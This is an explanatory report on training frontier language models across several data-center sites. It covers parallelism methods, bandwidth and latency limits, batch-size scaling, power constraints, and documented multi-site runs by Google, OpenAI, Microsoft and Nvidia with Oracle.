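# Training a frontier AI model across several sites instead of one giant cluster

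## Why is a frontier model normally trained in one place?

Training a large language model means adjusting its parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers, until it predicts text well. The largest models need so much arithmetic that developers divide it among tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, which run together for weeks or months. The chips are normally at one site, meaning one data center or campus with a fast local network. In multi-site training, chips at two or more sites work on the same model, regardless of who owns them.

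A developer with 20,000 suitable chips in each of five cities can do as much arithmetic per second as a rival with 100,000 in one building. It could easily train five separate models at once, one in each city. Training a single model on all the chips is harder because they have to exchange intermediate results throughout the run, and the links between cities are slower than the cables inside a building. How much harder depends on what the chips exchange and how often. This difficulty matters most to developers or countries that are behind the leading US labs and lack a single site of the largest size.

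### What happens in a training step

Training proceeds in steps. Each step begins with a batch of text, usually several million tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model's layers, predict each next token and score the errors. In the backward pass, they work back through the layers and compute, for every parameter, a small correction that would have reduced the error. The full list of corrections is called the gradient. A rule called the optimizer then updates the parameters using the gradient and running averages of past gradients. Because each step needs the parameters produced by the previous one, extra chips can shorten each step but cannot run the steps side by side.

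The amount of arithmetic follows a simple rule. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations on the way forward (a multiplication and an addition) and four on the way back, so

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for this training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, rounds this to 4 × 10²⁵.

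Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks ("experts") and each token passes through only a few of them. For these models, the rule counts only the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 685 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, according to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). This reduces only the arithmetic, because the gradient still has an entry for each of the 685 billion parameters. Such a model therefore has far more to communicate per unit of computing than one that uses all its parameters for every token, which makes it harder to train over slow links.

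At 16 million tokens per batch, training on 15.6 trillion tokens takes just under a million steps. Meta's run lasted 72 days, so each step averaged six or seven seconds. Larger batches would mean fewer, longer steps, but they are only efficient up to a point called the critical batch size. Past it, adding more text to a batch improves the update less and less, and the developer pays for computing that barely improves the model.

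### Four ways to divide the work

No single chip has enough memory to train a frontier model. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its gradient and the optimizer's records. For Llama 3.1 405B, that comes to 6.5 terabytes, which would fill more than 80 of the Nvidia H100 chips that Meta used. Developers therefore have to split the model as well as the data, and there are four main ways to do so. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes the traffic each creates.

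| Method | What the chips divide | What they exchange | How often | Usual reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | Gradients | Once per step | Can cross between sites |
| Pipeline parallelism | The layers, in consecutive blocks | The outputs of one block, and the matching corrections on the way back | At each block boundary, for every slice of the batch | Usually one site, sometimes several |
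| Tensor parallelism | The matrices inside each layer | Partial results | After every one or two matrix multiplications | A small group of chips with the fastest links |
| Expert parallelism | The experts inside each layer | Tokens on their way to and from experts | Twice per expert layer, and again on the way back | One site |

In data parallelism, each replica is a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Replicas do not communicate until the backward pass, when an all-reduce gives each one the average of all the gradients. They all then make the same update, so the copies stay identical. A single replica may occupy dozens or hundreds of chips. The exchange is large (about 810 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 405B, at two bytes per entry), but it happens once every several seconds, and chips can send part of it while the backward pass is still running. The natural way to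 split a run between sites is therefore to put different replicas at different sites. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo let replicas take many steps between exchanges.

Pipeline parallelism works like an assembly line. Each group of chips holds a consecutive set of the model's layers and passes its results to its neighbor. If the whole batch moved through at once, only one group could work at a time, so the software splits the batch into microbatches and feeds them in one after another. Some idle time, called the "pipeline bubble", remains while the pipeline fills and drains. Traffic runs only between neighbors, and its volume depends on the number of tokens and the width of the model, not on how many parameters each group holds. A long-distance link between two groups delays every microbatch, but the groups on both sides can stay busy if enough microbatches are in flight. A pipeline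 can therefore sometimes stretch between sites, which is most useful when no single site can hold a whole replica of the model.

Tensor parallelism tolerates slow connections much less well. Several chips each multiply by their own part of the same matrix, and they must combine the partial results before any of them can continue. Epoch AI counts two such exchanges per layer in both the forward and backward passes, so a 120-layer model needs 480 consecutive exchanges in every training step. Developers use tensor parallelism only over connections such as NVLink, Nvidia's link between neighboring chips.

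Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. A small router picks the experts for each token, the chips send the token's data to them, and the results come back to be merged. Since any chip may hold tokens for any other, this is an all-to-all exchange. Each chip sends an amount of data roughly proportional to its number of tokens, times the experts per token, times the width of the model. NVIDIA's engineers note that available bandwidth falls about tenfold when this traffic leaves a single machine for the network between machines, and that in designs like DeepSeek-V3 the exchange can take up to 60% of training time without special optimization. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a way to rearrange the traffic within one cluster that raised throughput by about 15%. The system gathered data between machines once, discarded what each machine did not need,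 and did the final sorting inside the machine. *HAPMoE* (2026), a paper on training with mixed hardware, describes the exchange as highly sensitive to uneven bandwidth, and bandwidth is very uneven when a long-distance line connects two fast clusters.

Large runs combine these methods. The training run for Falcon-180B used 4,096 chips to train 64 data-parallel replicas of the model, each split across 64 chips by 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism. A developer who had to spread that run over five cities would put 12 or 13 whole replicas in each, and only gradients would travel between cities.

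### Bandwidth, latency and the slowest machine

A link's bandwidth is how many bits it carries per second, and its latency is how long one bit takes to arrive. An operator can buy more bandwidth by laying or leasing more fiber, but no equipment can reduce latency below the time light takes to travel through the glass, which is about 5 milliseconds per 1,000 kilometers.

Epoch AI's analysis contains a formula that shows what this floor does to tensor parallelism. Suppose a model has N parameters and trains on 20N tokens, a widely used ratio, in batches of B tokens. The run then has 20N/B steps, and if it must finish in time t, each step can last at most tB/(20N). The step must be long enough for the exchanges inside it, four for each of L layers, each with latency d. Hence

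N ≤ tB / (80 × L × d).

With 120 layers, a batch of 4 million tokens and a latency of 9 microseconds, which is typical within a cluster, the largest model that could be trained in three months would have about 400 trillion parameters and take 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, far more than any current run. If the chips of one tensor-parallel group were 1,000 kilometers apart, the latency would be 5 milliseconds and the limit would drop to about 650 billion parameters and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more compute than Llama 3.1 405B used. A batch of 16 million tokens would raise the compute limit to about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These limits assume that the chips and links are otherwise infinitely fast, so the real ones would be much lower. At 100 kilometers, latency alone would allow a hundred times more compute than at 1,000 kilometers, but the chips would still need close to NVLink's bandwidth over the whole distance to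 exchange their partial results.

Waiting lowers utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into training the model. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common at the time. In theory, they could have done 10²⁶ FLOP in 72 days. They did 4 × 10²⁵, so utilization was about 40%, even on a single cluster built for the purpose. Epoch AI expects communication to become a problem for larger runs even on a single cluster. It estimated that 2024 hardware could train efficiently up to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, although faster growth in batch sizes could raise that limit to 3 × 10³⁰. A multi-site run has the same losses, plus those from communication between sites.

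Synchronized training also moves at the pace of its slowest part. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces how one slow chip can hold up thousands. The chip delays its tensor-parallel group, which delays its stage of the pipeline and so its replica's gradient, and every other replica waits for that gradient at the all-reduce. The study covered 3,079 training jobs run at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, from January to May 2024, each on at least 128 chips, and simulated how fast each would have run had all the chips kept pace. Stragglers slowed 42.5% of the jobs by 10% or more, and the worst-hit jobs wasted 45% of their computing. Common causes were software that divided the layers unevenly, microbatches that contained longer texts than others, and programs that paused to clear their memory. Faulty hardware was seldom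 the cause.

ByteDance's conditions were close to ideal, because each job ran on identical chips and the network had spare capacity. Five sites with different chips and shared lines between them would have neither advantage. Lin and colleagues report that developers rarely adopt known remedies, such as ignoring late updates, because they fear harming the model's accuracy.

### Frontier scale in late 2026

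Frontier scale means the training compute of the largest current models, which outsiders have to estimate because the leading labs seldom publish it. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That figure is based on public statements from xAI, which Epoch AI says are often vague. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If Grok 4 was on that trend, the largest models of December 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but they could use much less if Grok 4 was ahead of it. A range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP seems a reasonable working estimate.

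The chips needed can be counted in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the speed of one H100 as 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. The unit leaves out memory and networking, so two sites with equal counts may train at different speeds. At 40% utilization over 90 days, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP requires about 160,000 H100-equivalents, and one of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP requires about 800,000.

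A handful of single sites can hold a run like that. The largest by computing speed is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which SpaceXAI owns and shares with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates its capacity at 1.11 million H100-equivalents and its power at 946 megawatts. At 40% utilization, the whole site could do almost 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. SpaceX told investors in a May 2026 filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that its next model, Grok 5, was in training there. The largest site by power is Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 megawatts according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). These estimates are based largely on satellite images of cooling equipment. They fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the ranking of the largest sites is uncertain.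 The upward trend is clearer, with the record for a single site doubling every seven months since August 2024 by Epoch AI's count.

Followers have much less computing power at any one site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. On the same assumptions, that site would take about six months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP and two and a half years to perform 5 × 10²⁷. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026.

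The leading labs' chips are also spread across several sites. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a user of five large sites in Texas, Wisconsin, Georgia and elsewhere, some of which it shares with Microsoft. Together they held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by May 2026, more than any single site. But a leading lab can choose to keep its largest training run at one site, while a follower may have no site big enough.

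### Three ways to join scattered chips

Multi-site training covers three quite different arrangements, and the links set them apart more than the chips do.

A large company can join a few of its big sites with dedicated fiber. Each site holds tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and the company can add fiber until bandwidth is no longer the main constraint. Companies usually do this to get enough electricity. In 2024 Epoch AI expected power to limit the growth of training before chips or data did. It forecast that by 2030 a single campus might draw 1 to 5 gigawatts, while a US network of sites might supply one developer with 2 to 45 gigawatts. *Data Centers 2026*, from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, describes training across buildings and campuses as a growing focus and points to Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, each of which spans several campuses.

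A startup, a university group or a government is more likely to rent a few clusters from different providers, each with perhaps hundreds or thousands of chips. The network inside each cluster is fast enough for tensor and expert parallelism, so a cluster can hold whole replicas of the model. Traffic between clusters goes over ordinary wide-area links, which carry far less data, and the renter can do little to increase their capacity.

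The last arrangement connects many small machines over the internet. It is called decentralized training when the machines have several owners. Connections are slow and uneven, and volunteers come and go. Memory is also limited. A good machine with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes, enough for a model of about 40 billion parameters at 16 bytes per parameter. If the model is larger, each replica has to be split across several machines, and then both the gradients and the pipeline's traffic must cross the slow links.

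## How fast must the links be to keep distant sites in step?

The most direct way to train one model at several sites is ordinary data parallelism, in which each site holds whole replicas of the model and the sites exchange gradients at every step. The resulting model is as good as one trained on a single cluster, so the only question is whether the links are fast enough to keep the chips busy.

### From gradient size to bandwidth

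With two sites, each sends the other its whole gradient and both compute the average, so the link carries one gradient in each direction per step. With more sites, sending everything to everyone would be wasteful. An efficient all-reduce cuts the gradient into as many pieces as there are sites and makes each site responsible for one piece. The site collects the others' versions of its piece, adds them up and sends the total back out. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, the paper behind Epoch AI's analysis of data movement, derive the minimum traffic for an exchange of this kind. For M sites, N parameters, b bits per value and a step of T seconds, each site needs in each direction

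bandwidth = 2 × (M − 1)/M × N × b / T.

M is the number of sites, because replicas at the same site can average their gradients locally first. The factor in front is 1 for two sites and 1.5 for four, and it never reaches 2, so adding sites increases the load on each site only a little.

A model with a trillion parameters and 16-bit gradients has 16 terabits of gradients to send at each step, so two sites with a 10-second step need 1.6 terabits per second (Tbps) each way. That is a minimum because it spreads the transfer over the entire step, while the gradients only become available during the backward pass, starting with the last layers. If the sites waited until the backward pass was over, and the developer accepted a delay of 5%, the transfer would have to finish in half a second and the link would need 32 Tbps.

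The table shows how long it takes to send one such gradient over different links. The speeds come from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* and *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

| Link | Speed | Time to send 16 terabits |
|---|---|---|
| Home internet, upload | 60 megabits per second | 3 days |
| Business internet | 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
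| One channel on a long-distance fiber | 800 gigabits per second | 20 seconds |
| One pair of fibers with 64 channels | 51 Tbps | 0.3 seconds |
| MAREA, a transatlantic cable | 200 Tbps | 0.08 seconds |

Two channels on one fiber pair would therefore meet the 1.6 Tbps minimum, and the whole pair would easily exceed the stricter requirement.

The length of a step is not a free choice, however. It equals the arithmetic in the step (6 × active parameters × batch size) divided by the FLOP per second that all the sites together achieve, S. Putting this into the formula gives, for two sites and a batch of B tokens,

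bandwidth = (b/6) × (total parameters / active parameters) × S/B.

The required link speed does not depend on the model's size. Faster chips require faster links, larger batches reduce the requirement, and a mixture-of-experts design multiplies it by the ratio of total to active parameters. Meta would have needed about 1.1 Tbps to split the Llama 3.1 405B run between two sites. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, a ratio of 33. At that ratio, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days with batches of 100 million tokens would need about 110 Tbps between two sites. Three pairs of fibers could carry that much traffic, but ordinary internet connections are far too slow.

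Home connections are slower still. Epoch AI calculated how long DeepSeek-V3, which it counts at 671 billion parameters, would take to train with ordinary data parallelism at 60 megabits per second. The model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. With 32-bit gradients and many participants, each machine has to move almost two full gradients per update, or 43 terabits. That takes eight days, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years. Adding participants would not help, because each one needs the averaged gradient before starting the next step, and 16-bit gradients would only halve the time. At this speed, machines could complete an exchange within ten minutes only for models of up to about 600 million parameters. Training larger models over such links requires exchanging less often or sending much less each time.

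### Distance matters little for one exchange per step

Signals take about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so a distance of 1,000 kilometers adds only 5 milliseconds, or 0.05%, to a 10-second step. In its 2024 report on the limits to scaling, Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometer loop through the major US data centers, where one full exchange would spend 110 milliseconds in transit. Even with that delay, a 300-day run could fit in 240 million updates, while Llama 3.1 405B needed only about a million.

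Distant sites are much harder to keep in step if their chips have to exchange results within every layer, as in tensor parallelism. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers. At four exchanges per layer, one pass forward and back requires 244 exchanges in sequence, or 1.2 seconds of waiting at 1,000 kilometers. Memory limits force the chips to split a large batch into many microbatches, and running 16 in succession would mean 20 seconds of waiting in a step that should last 10. Software can hide some of the delay by working on one microbatch while another is in transit, but it cannot reduce the amount of data sent. Each exchange carries 7,168 values per token, so a batch of 63 million tokens requires about 1,800 terabits each way per step, compared with 26 terabits for the gradient. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, data parallelism did best when latency was the bottleneck, because it incurs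 the network delay only twice per batch.

### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI has detailed a much larger design, which places data centers next to 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern US and joins them in a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber. Each plant has roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The sites draw 10 gigawatts in total and hold 3.7 million Nvidia chips. In about 100 days they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

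With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run takes 1.8 million updates of just under 5 seconds each. Epoch AI allows 250 milliseconds per update for the sites to exchange gradients. Even if computing stopped during every exchange, this would lengthen the run by at most five days. Light needs 24 milliseconds to go around the ring, and the switches add less than one. The gradient is about 1.15 petabits (1.15 million gigabits). Sending it takes 190 milliseconds if neighboring sites are linked at 6 petabits per second in each direction, which brings the whole exchange to about 220 milliseconds.

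Such a link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, but it would be cheap by the standards of the project. Burying a cable with about 120 fiber pairs would cost $290 million, and switches for the 23 sites would cost another $120 million. The total of $410 million compares with about $90 billion to build the data centers and $150 billion for the servers. This estimate is probably too low, because Epoch AI's list of costs omits the optical transceivers at the two ends of every channel. The ring would need about 345,000 transceivers running at 800 gigabits per second each. Even at $20,000 apiece, they would add only $7 billion, or 3% of the cost of the sites and servers.

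### What spreading out gains, and what it costs

A company would train across several sites mainly to get enough electricity. Utilities build their grids for peak demand, so many plants stand idle most of the year, but the spare capacity is scattered. The most Epoch AI found at one plant was about 800 megawatts, in Maryland. Epoch also cites a study by Norris and colleagues (2025), which found that the existing US grid could support 76 gigawatts of new data centers if those centers cut their consumption for 22 hours a year. A multi-site run could shift work to other regions during those hours. Utilities may also prefer several medium-sized customers to one giant, because a medium-sized customer would be easier to replace if it went bankrupt. A developer can expand a network by adding sites, while local transmission lines limit how far a single campus can grow.

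Smaller sites still face grid problems. Epoch AI notes that US utilities take more than 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts, and every site in its own design exceeds that size. Lorica (2026), in *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, considers going much smaller, by replacing a 1-gigawatt campus with forty 25-megawatt sites. In a simulation for San Francisco, two AI sites that together drew 11 megawatts exceeded a transformer's capacity. A modeled 25-megawatt site near Houston had spare power at night but almost none on summer afternoons. Half of 55 utility pricing plans treat a 25-megawatt customer as large, and a new rule in parts of the eastern US combines related facilities within a mile of each other once their joint demand reaches 50 megawatts. A network therefore gains most when its sites are far apart and each has spare capacity at its own grid connection.

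Epoch AI concedes that spreading training across sites has drawbacks. Every long-distance link is one more thing that can fail, and saving progress, scheduling work and synchronizing all become more complicated. The builder needs permits from many local authorities, permission to lay fiber across state lines, and skilled workers in every location. A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because it can run any scheme designed for scattered sites, while a new scheme that needs more communication might only work on a campus. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can get power for and to spread out mainly at scales above 10 gigawatts.

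### Why batches can grow only so far

Better links cannot remove another limit, the critical batch size. This limit exists because the gradient from a batch only estimates the best direction to change the parameters. While the estimate is noisy, doubling the batch halves the number of steps, so twice as many chips finish in half the time. Once the estimate is good, the information in additional tokens is mostly redundant.

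Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, tested a formula for this trade-off that McCandlish and colleagues had proposed in 2018. Let B be the batch size and B_crit the critical batch size. To reach a given quality, a run needs

tokens = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B),

where D_min is the fewest tokens that could do it, with very small batches, and S_min the fewest steps, with unlimited ones.

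| Batch size (critical = 1) | Tokens and compute (minimum = 1) | Steps (minimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

Suppose a developer already trains at the critical batch size and adds enough sites to quadruple both the chips and the batch. The run goes only 1.6 times as fast and uses 2.5 times the compute. The developer could instead keep the batch the same size and divide it among more sites. Each step then gets shorter, but every site still has to exchange the full gradient, so the required bandwidth rises in proportion as the step shrinks. As more sites are added, the delay in the fiber eventually takes up most of the step.

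Much therefore depends on how large the critical batch is for a frontier model. For *Power Lines*, Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras trained hundreds of small models and found that the critical batch grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, whatever the size of the model. Zhang and colleagues (2024) had independently found almost the same exponent with a different setup. Epoch AI used *Power Lines* to set the batches of 1.1 billion tokens in its 10-gigawatt design, but the extrapolation is a long one. One of the larger runs in the study, with 3.3 billion parameters, used about 100 billion tokens, and Epoch AI's hypothetical run uses 20,000 times as many. If the true critical batch were a quarter of the estimate, the same result would take 2.5 times the compute.

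Even if the estimate is right, a run at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum number of tokens. The five-day delay in Epoch AI's design does not account for the extra tokens. A single campus with faster exchanges could take shorter steps with smaller batches, and so need fewer tokens.

Bergsma and colleagues also found that small models trained on a lot of text make better use of large batches. With large batches, models with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter trained faster and used less compute than models with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. This favors multi-site training, because a smaller model has a smaller gradient and the extra text raises the critical batch size.

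### The 2024 forecast and what has changed

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used simulations to estimate that the largest efficient three-month run is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. They modeled a single cluster of H100s in machines of eight, with NVLink inside each machine and a slower network between machines. They looked for the run size at which utilization fell below 80% of what one chip can sustain alone. Larger runs need more chips to finish in three months, but batches and matrices grow more slowly than the number of chips. Each chip therefore gets smaller pieces of work, until moving the pieces takes longer than multiplying them. The simulations left out hardware failures, so the estimate is somewhat optimistic.

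The assumption about batch size affected the result most. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph let the critical batch size grow with the sixth root of training compute, so a tenfold larger batch required a million times more compute. When they used the cube root instead, based on data from DeepSeek, the limit rose to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, a figure they considered rather optimistic.

The evidence since then favors something in between. If the critical batch grows with the square root of the number of tokens, and developers increase tokens and parameters in equal proportion, then the critical batch grows with the fourth root of compute. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a scaling law that treats the number of steps and the batch size as separate quantities and agrees with earlier measurements of the critical batch.

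Newer optimizers may raise the limit further. AdamW, long the standard choice, adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon and SOAP use the relationships between parameters in a matrix. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compares the three on mixture-of-experts models at NVIDIA. A model with 72 billion parameters reached a lower loss with Muon and batches of 50 million tokens than with AdamW and 25 million. For a 30-billion-parameter model, Muon with batches of 75 million tokens gave benchmark scores close to those of AdamW with 25 million. In tests with batches of up to 100 million tokens, Muon and SOAP still performed well, while AdamW did worse. By the bandwidth formula, tripling the batch size allows links to be a third as fast. However, the 72-billion-parameter model did worse at mathematics with Muon, and the largest runs used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth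 of Grok 4's compute.

Nvidia's newer racks also connect 72 chips by NVLink, up from eight. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that connecting a whole cluster by NVLink would raise the limit for H100s to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the new racks are a step in that direction. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design uses these racks and reaches 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is above the 2024 limit, but Epoch AI simply assumes that coordination inside each site works.

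No known run has tested the forecast. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one-fortieth of the forecast limit of 2 × 10²⁸. At Epoch AI's growth rate of fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach that limit around the end of 2027. Developers can also train for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of its duration, so training for six months instead of three would raise the limit to about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 16 times the upper estimate for the largest models of December 2026.

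## Which large developers have trained across several sites?

Google, OpenAI and Meta have all released models trained on more than one cluster, data center or building. Nvidia and Oracle have measured how much performance a test run lost over a distance of 1,000 kilometers, and Microsoft has built a private fiber network for runs over similar distances. The companies disclose different details and usually omit the distance between sites.

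| Run | Distance | Chips | Reported efficiency | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | Several data centers, distance undisclosed | Several pods of 4,096 TPU v4 chips | 97% goodput | Released model |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | Several data centers, distance undisclosed | Several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips | 93% goodput | Released model |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Several clusters, distance undisclosed | Undisclosed | None | Released model |
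| Llama 4 (Meta) | Several buildings, probably 10 to 20 km apart | More than 100,000 Nvidia chips | "High" utilization, no figure | Released model |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia and Oracle) | About 1,000 km | 3,072 Nvidia chips | 96% of single-site speed | Demonstration |

### Google's Gemini models

Google has the longest record of training across several sites. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, states that Google trained the largest, Gemini Ultra, in multiple data centers. Google used its own TPU v4 chips, which come in pods of 4,096 with a dedicated network inside each pod. It divided the model among the chips within a pod and used data parallelism between pods, so only gradients had to travel between data centers. The pods trained synchronously, and Google found its network fast enough for that.

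*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports the same arrangement for Gemini 2.5, with newer chips in pods of 8,960. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on how governments might oversee such runs, lists Gemini 1.5 as another example.

With this design, moving from one site to several is a fairly small change. A large Google run needs several pods even on one campus. A pod of Ironwood, Google's 2025 chip, has about the computing speed of 21,000 H100s, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days would take about eight pods. If Google put four of them in another city, the links that carry the gradients would be longer and probably slower, but the rest of the training setup could stay the same.

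The goodput figures do not measure how much the distance between sites slowed training. Goodput is the share of cluster time that goes into useful training steps after failures and restarts, and a slow link that lengthens every step does not reduce it. Both Gemini runs also used several data centers, so the drop from 97% to 93% does not compare one site with many. Jouppi and colleagues note that the earlier run was smaller, so it had fewer parts that could fail.

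A chip can return a wrong result without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. The Gemini team expected this to affect the training of its largest model every week or two. In data parallelism, a wrong gradient from one site is averaged with the others and so reaches every replica. Google made its system fully deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same outputs and engineers could repeat a suspicious step to trace the fault.

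Outsiders have had to infer where Google's sites are. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published by Transformer, says it is unclear how many sites were used to train the first Gemini or how far apart they were. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes Google's two main multi-site regions, around Omaha and Columbus. The Omaha region has three sites about 24 kilometers apart and a fourth about 80 kilometers away in Lincoln, Nebraska. The analysts expected each region to reach about a gigawatt by 2026 and thought Google might eventually connect the two. The delay over such distances would be negligible. But the analysis does not show that Google trained any particular Gemini model at these sites.

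### GPT-4.5

OpenAI has said much less. In a video from April 2025, its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that GPT-4.5 needed more computing power than before and that this "was not available as part of one cluster". Glenn Lockwood's notes, *GPT 4.5*, include a transcript of the remark. OpenAI therefore used what Tootoonchian called multicluster training, and had to change how its software managed the state of the run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) also refers to Microsoft's supercomputers in the plural.

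OpenAI has confirmed only that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5. It has not said whether they were in neighboring buildings or in different states. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* counts the model as a case of training in multiple data centers, which is plausible, but acknowledges that the distances are not public.

Tootoonchian said the run was at the edge of what the team could keep up with. The estimated time to completion started at roughly two years and fell to a practical length as engineers fixed problems. OpenAI did not say how much of the early slowness came from joining clusters. For the next tenfold increase, Tootoonchian wanted better fault tolerance above all, including a network that would work around its own failures.

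OpenAI and Microsoft now have a network of this kind. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes a protocol that spreads each transfer over many paths and avoids broken ones. The companies run it in their largest training clusters and have used it to train their latest frontier models. With this design, a single cluster can hold well over 100,000 chips, so OpenAI may need to combine clusters less often than it did for GPT-4.5. It is still unclear whether any of the newer models were trained on more than one cluster.

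### Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites

Microsoft opened a data center near Atlanta in October 2025 and connected it to a sister site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Both are part of Microsoft's Fairwater family of AI data centers. Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it spread the work across distant places because of the land and power available there. It deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for the network, laying new cables and repurposing old ones.

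Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in 2025 that the network supports up to 400 terabits per second (Tbps). If two sites could use all of that, they would have well over the 110 Tbps needed for a 10²⁷ FLOP run with a mixture-of-experts model as sparse as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Microsoft also says the network can support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. Sending the 16-bit gradient of a 100-trillion-parameter model across the network would take four seconds at full speed.

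The networks within each site are still far faster than the one between sites. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), each chip at a Fairwater site has an 800-gigabit connection to the others. For 100,000 chips this adds up to 80,000 Tbps, two hundred times the capacity Guthrie gave for the long-distance network. Tensor and expert parallelism would therefore have to stay within a site.

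Microsoft has not named a model that it or OpenAI trained across both sites. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Microsoft, described the network as several sites supporting one job. But Microsoft also presents it as a way to move different workloads between sites, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. These jobs can run separately and need much less communication than a single training run. Mark Russinovich, Microsoft's chief technology officer for Azure, said of training across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". His statement is consistent with Google's earlier runs if the data centers Google used were all in one region.

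Microsoft's spending suggests that it is serious about training across sites. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Transformer that the company had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion, which he took as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train across data centers. However, the individual sites are growing quickly too. Epoch AI estimates that Fairwater Wisconsin has 446,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, the site could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, which is within the estimated range for the largest models of late 2026. Epoch AI projects that the site will have ten times as much capacity by the second quarter of 2028.

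### A measured run over 1,000 kilometers

Nvidia and Oracle have made the best measurement of how much distance slows training, which Nvidia describes in a post on its NeMo training software. Engineers first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 Nvidia chips at an Oracle data center in Chicago. They then split the same number of chips equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel there and back. Chip utilization fell from 51% to 49%, so training across the two sites ran at 96% of the single-site speed.

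The method was data parallelism with a hierarchical all-reduce, which has three stages. The chips at each site first add up their gradients, leaving each chip with one piece of the site's total. Each chip then exchanges its piece with the other site. Finally, the chips at each site collect the finished pieces from one another. The long link therefore carries one combined gradient per site instead of one for every replica. The software also splits the transfer into chunks and sends them while the chips are computing. Each site keeps its own copy of the optimizer state, so it doesn't have to be sent over the link.

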